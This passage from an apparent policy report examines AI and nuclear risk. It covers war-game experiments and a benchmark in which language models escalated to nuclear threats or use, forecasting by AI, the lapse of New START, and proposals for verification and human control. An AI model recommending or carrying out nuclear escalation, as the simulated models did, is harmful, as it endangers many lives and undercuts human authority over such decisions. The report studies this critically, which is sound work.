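| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | 7% (one game) | 14% (two games, both through accidents) |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

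The win totals leave out games between copies of the same model. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took, returning their forces to where they had started, made up 6.9% of all moves.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, the median of its most extreme action per game was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, the median was 900, which is between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing to destroy them.

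In a 20-turn game against GPT-5.2, Gemini based its predictions on its opponent's earlier behaviour, which became a poor guide as the turn limit approached. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but made only a conventional attack. Gemini predicted another conventional attack on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

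The rules and the prompts probably explain much of the violence. The models could not win territory by making concessions, and civilian deaths did not affect the scoring. One scenario included a warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and a call for decisive nuclear action. In another, the models read that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that, because only some scenarios had deadlines, he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. No people played the same games, so it is unclear how much more restrained they would have been.

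But all three models played under the same general rules and behaved very differently. The games are therefore better evidence of how models differ, and of how sharply a model's behaviour can change with its situation, than of how often any AI system would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

### The same question, asked five times

A much larger test used single questions instead of games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country making the decision to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

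In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended one of the two nuclear options. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never recommended it.

This differs greatly from the 95% in Payne's games, partly because the two figures measure different things. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, so a typical game involved about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the way each side's escalation provoked the other.

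The benchmark's most important result for predictability is that the models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation is unsurprising, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that lets models vary their wording. But an official who asks a question only once would not know that a second answer might be different.

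A model that answers consistently can still recommend using nuclear weapons. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation more often than any other, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%.

The share of nuclear recommendations also varied with the country in the decision-maker's role. Averaged across the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may not be bias, since some countries' real policies rely more on early nuclear threats. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the models' answers when advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

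The multiple-choice format left out some sensible answers. In the follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the options and propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 arms control proposals were some form of conditional cooperation. A real adviser could also ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side.

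The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, but an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in 2024, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed. That game had no nuclear options. The same year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries and found that most of them escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

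Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. Developers have also released newer models than the ones Payne and Jensen's team tested, and these may behave differently. Such changes can also make prediction harder, because a government that carefully studied the model its rival used last year could be wrong about the one the rival uses now.

### Forecasting what states will do

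AI could make crises more predictable if it were good at forecasting, and its forecasts have improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its best AI programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in the spring of 2026. In the summer 2026 round, they led by only 0.26 points (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

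Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals. A government would therefore have to choose its forecasting software carefully.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar progress against people with outstanding forecasting records. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that they were close, although he now works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

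It is much harder to know whether this skill carries over to nuclear crises. Forecasting contests ask about events that happen within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. With hundreds of results, the organisers can tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Nobody can test forecasts of nuclear war this way. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. After ten years without a war, the evidence would favour the second forecaster by only about 1.1 to 1, and after 80 years by only about 2 to 1.

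Matching the professionals also means less on such questions, because there is no evidence that they can forecast nuclear war well either.

The skill is more likely to carry over to the smaller events that make up a crisis. A government could ask its forecasters whether a rival will test a missile this month, call up reservists or attend a planned meeting. Such events happen often enough for the government to check its forecasters' accuracy in ordinary times, and the forecasts could help leaders judge whether tension is rising or falling.

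A crisis may begin with something the rival has never done before. In 1962 American analysts did not expect Khrushchev to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and software trained on his earlier behaviour would probably not have predicted it either. The informed players in CSIS's games thought a rival's software would treat war as a rare event, and so would be unlikely to mistake extra reconnaissance flights for an attack. For the same reason, it could fail to identify a real attack.

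Payne's games are a small, artificial test of forecasting in a crisis. Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were within 50 points on the hidden scale about 66% of the time, and were too low by 200 points or more only 6% of the time. But Payne found that the models could be badly wrong at the decisive moments, as Gemini was on turn 19, so a good average record doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast when it matters most.

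Forecasting contests also have no opponent trying to make the forecast fail. A government that knows its rival is using AI to predict its moves could deliberately mislead it, or keep its plans out of any data the AI might see. And sometimes the leaders have not yet made up their minds, so there is no decision to discover.

### From games to governments

The experiments with AI models would be most alarming if governments planned to let such models make decisions in a crisis, but there is no public evidence that any government does. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues, much as Horowitz does, that leaders want to make these decisions themselves. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, but China would be unlikely to advertise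 its most secret nuclear projects.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said publicly in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. But Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has made no such pledge, so the wording of its statements leaves some doubt.

AI Frontiers goes further and argues that leaders would not blindly follow an AI system's advice against their own judgement. That is plausible for the final decision, but AI can influence a decision much earlier. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders could already use Claude to produce ranked lists of targets. AI Frontiers also notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. If a model wrote the first list of options in a crisis, it could narrow a leader's choices without any authority to decide, and automation bias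 would increase its influence.

People can also resist such advice. In a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, the players slowed down to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. That could prevent a mistake, but it would also take time.

Better evidence would come from giving experienced officials the same crisis with and without AI advice, then comparing how much their decisions varied. Payne's games and the benchmark cannot show how AI advice affects leaders' decisions, because no person made the final choice in either. The CSIS players made their own choices, but the experiment varied what they knew about their rival's AI, not the advice they received.

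A rival trying to predict a leader who used AI advice would have to guess which model the staff used, how they worded the question, and how seriously the leader took the answer. Much of this uncertainty would exist without AI, because a rival also has to guess which human advisers a leader will listen to.

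## Which agreements and practices could keep nuclear rivals predictable?

Since 2020, the United States and Russia have lost most of their official information about each other's nuclear forces, for reasons unrelated to AI. New START, the last treaty limiting those forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

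### The end of New START

New START allowed the United States and Russia to each make up to 18 inspections a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. The two governments also exchanged complete data on their forces every six months and sent about 2,000 notifications a year, for example when a missile moved.

Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which satellites can't do. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how they chose one missile at short notice and how the host could cover its warheads to hide their design. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

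Most of this had stopped long before New START expired. The dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* and Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023).

| Date | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Inspections by both sides | The COVID-19 pandemic |
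| August 2022 | Any early return of inspectors to Russian sites | Russia cited problems with access to American sites |
| Early 2023 | Russian data, notifications and missile-test measurements | Russia objected to American support for Ukraine |
| June 2023 | American reports on the status and location of missiles and launchers | A response to Russia |
| February 2026 | The legal limits | The two countries had agreed no successor |

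Very little has replaced New START. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Russia can no longer send inspectors to check whether the United States is doing so. A separate 1988 agreement, under which the two countries notify each other of ballistic-missile launches, did not end with New START.

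On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps for limiting arsenals or managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). By December there were still no negotiations in any format.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from AI

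The losses in the table resulted from the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a dispute over whether China should join the next treaty. China was never part of New START, and it never had an inspection system with the United States that AI could have eroded.

Without New START's inspections and data, it is harder to know how many warheads a rival has deployed. Advances in AI also make it harder to know whether submarines and mobile launchers can stay hidden. Neither reviving the treaty nor stopping AI research would settle both questions. A government unsure about both may plan for the worst on each and build more weapons than either doubt alone would justify.

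Nobody has measured how much AI and the loss of inspections and data each make nuclear rivals less predictable. That loss is documented between the United States and Russia, but AI's effect on the survival of their nuclear forces is still mostly a forecast.

### Supporting stable baselines

Notifications are the easiest way to support a baseline of normal activity. Suppose a country sends launchers out of their bases for exercises 20 times a year and announces 19 of these in advance. A rival's warning software then has one unexplained departure a year to report instead of 20. Each announcement also gives the software a labelled example of an exercise, a kind of data it lacks. But a government planning an attack could announce an exercise as cover. The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing to limit how many launchers leave at once, so that a larger departure would be alarming even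 if announced.

An incidents agreement for autonomous systems would extend the 1972 Incidents at Sea rules to drones and uncrewed ships. Governments could agree on minimum distances from submarine bases and early-warning radars, signals that identify a craft as uncrewed, and a way to report malfunctions. In 1972, an admiral could discipline a reckless captain, but an uncrewed craft's behaviour depends on software that its owner can change overnight. Officers at the annual incident reviews would therefore also have to discuss programming. A government could blame a deliberate intrusion on a fault, and its rival would struggle to prove otherwise. Still, radar can show how close a drone came, so compliance would be easier to check than under most agreements about AI.

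Governments could also promise not to follow ballistic-missile submarines out of port, or to keep attack submarines and sonar drones out of agreed patrol areas. Countries with small fleets, such as Britain and France, would benefit most. However, hunters try to be quiet, so a navy could break the promise unnoticed, and a defender that did notice might have to reveal how it did so. Navies would also want to keep tracking attack submarines in the same waters. A limit on laying seabed listening cables near a rival's ports would be easier to monitor, since ships have to lay the cables, but it would not cover better software for sonars navies already own.

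### Supporting bounded uncertainty

Even without a treaty, hardware limits how fast either side can expand. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, but reloading its submarines would take many months because each has to return to port. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

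American intelligence has so far estimated Russia's warhead numbers fairly well without inspectors. The State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number. But its analysts could still draw on data that Russia supplied until early 2023, which becomes less useful every year. Resuming the data exchanges would help even if inspections remained impossible. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) goes further and proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces.

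Satellites could do part of the inspectors' work. One of the Federation's researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's launchers and track bombers. The monitored state could help by parking its mobile launchers in the open on request, as START once required. Automatic change detection is well suited to this kind of monitoring.

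Verification also tolerates delay and error much better than targeting does. If skies are clear enough for an optical satellite 30% of the time, daily attempts have about a 97% chance of producing at least one usable image within ten days (1 − 0.7¹⁰, assuming each day's weather is independent). An attacker can't wait that long. If the software misses one launcher in 100, the verifier's count is off by only 1%, but an attacker may face retaliation from the missed launcher.

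But satellites cannot replace the inspectors' warhead counts. Software that checks thousands of sites will also raise false suspicions of cheating. Under New START, the two governments could take such questions to a joint commission, which ended with the treaty.

### Supporting observable indicators

A hotline lets a government explain a worrying sign before its rival acts on it. That may become more important as AI makes it easier to fake a video of launchers leaving their bases. The government could tell its rival where to point a satellite to see the launchers still parked. This would be more convincing than a denial alone, since an attacker would also deny it. The hotline would need encryption strong enough to stop anyone else from forging the government's messages.

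Governments could also discuss how they use AI in warning systems, and might disclose whether software can raise an alert without a person's approval and who checks its output. They would probably keep their alarm thresholds secret, because a rival who knew them could keep its activity just below those levels. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with the specific features of AI systems that each state finds destabilising. Sharing the warning data is harder. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for that purpose, but it never opened.

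The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France already have a forum for such talks. Their officials met in New York in October 2026 to discuss their nuclear doctrines, but none of the five governments has described the discussion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

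### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree* (2024). This was the first time the United States and China had agreed on this, according to Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Most other nuclear-armed states have accepted the principle in some form, but Russia's position is unclear, and Israel and North Korea have not publicly accepted it.

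They have been much less willing to accept broader texts. The table compares the Biden-Xi statement with two of these. The information on the Seoul summit comes from GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, and the information on the United Nations vote comes from *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) by RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

| Text | What people must control | Response |
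|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit on military AI, 2024 | All actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons | About 60 countries agreed; China did not |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China agreed |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Passed, but every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against |

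The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records the vote on the resolution as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted no. It also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it said could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That resolution passed 167 to 5, according to the United Nations, with Russia, Israel and North Korea also voting against it.

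The Biden-Xi pledge leaves out most of what AI might do before a leader decides. Software could still identify an attack, estimate its size and list possible responses. The pledge also doesn't cover conventional forces that use AI to track launchers or submarines, so both governments could keep it while making each other's forces less secure.

Two governments could sign the same agreement and understand it differently, because even the basic terms are unsettled. Su and colleagues found that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for technical command systems, whereas the American definition includes the infrastructure for gathering information, planning and making decisions.

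Nobody outside a government can easily check such a pledge, either. Satellites can't photograph a change in a warning program the way they can a new missile silo. Inspectors who examined the code might learn how to attack it, and the owner could replace it after they left. A state could show visitors that two officers have to turn keys before a launch, but the visitors wouldn't learn how much those officers rely on a computer's advice. The pledges may still influence what governments buy and how they train their officers.

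The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes a binding commitment to human control, along with technical "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be as simple as a one-way connection that lets AI software receive data from a nuclear network but not send it commands. This would prevent the software from sending an unauthorised order, but it could still give a leader a misleading report.

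### Fail-safe reviews

A government can check its own systems without a rival's agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes these as comprehensive, independent and periodic studies of how to protect nuclear and related systems from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

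AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that testers can adequately check a technology. A new review might therefore begin by mapping where AI already influences nuclear decisions, including through ordinary intelligence and military networks. Reviewers could then feed the software false data, or give officers a mistaken alert during an exercise and see how many challenge it. They would have to repeat these tests after major software updates.

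These reviews don't require verification because each country examines itself, without having to disclose its weaknesses to its rival. But they do little to reassure the rival directly. A government could announce that it had held a review and describe the methods, but outsiders would have to take its word for the results. The main benefit is fewer accidents, which would make both countries safer even if neither trusted the other.

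### Information that reassures and information that helps an attacker

Monitoring good enough to reassure a rival may also show it where to aim. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in arms control generally, and it also applies to disclosure between rivals. New START's rules kept this risk low by letting inspectors count warheads without seeing their design.

AI could weaken such precautions because software can combine details that reveal little separately. At 2,000 notifications a year, ten years of records would contain about 20,000 dated examples of how the two forces operate. Software trained on them might identify which units move together or when launchers are usually out of service. There is no public evidence that either country has used the records this way, but a government negotiating a new treaty would have to consider the possibility.

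Delay removes some of the danger of reporting launcher positions. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can be almost 1,000 kilometres away after a day, so yesterday's position confirms that it exists but is of little use for targeting it. A country could also give its rival an encrypted list of where every launcher was at noon on a certain day. The rival would choose a few entries, receive the keys to only those, and compare them with satellite images from that day. The country could not alter the list afterwards, and the other positions would stay secret as long as the rival could not break the encryption.

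These methods do not solve the political problem for China, which has long argued that its arsenal is too small for it to join reduction talks with the United States and Russia. Even visits are sensitive. CNN reported in October that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that this was untrue.

### The case against limits

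Some opponents of limits expect AI to strengthen deterrence. In 2019 two American writers on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an AI-based system that could order retaliation based on decisions made in advance. An enemy would then gain nothing by killing the president. But submarines that can survive an attack already provide much of that protection, and an automated system might retaliate against an attack that had not happened.

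Others expect AI to improve warning and fear that limits on its use would deprive officers of tools that could catch a false alarm or a real attack. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a precise, stealthy attack could push states to adopt AI faster. These concerns are a good argument against banning AI from warning systems, but not against the Biden-Xi pledge, which leaves officers free to use AI as long as people make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

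A government that is good at finding its rival's forces may want to keep that advantage, especially against a small nuclear power it hopes to disarm in a war. If it accepted limits on tracking submarines, it would give up some of that advantage to make the rival less afraid and less likely to fire early. It might not think that a fair trade, particularly if it doubts that the rival would comply. Some members of the House Armed Services Committee made a similar complaint about New START in 2023, saying that unenforceable agreements do nothing for American security. The objection applies most strongly to promises about software and the quiet pursuit of submarines, and least to exercise notifications and minimum distances for drones, which a rival can check with its own satellites and radars.
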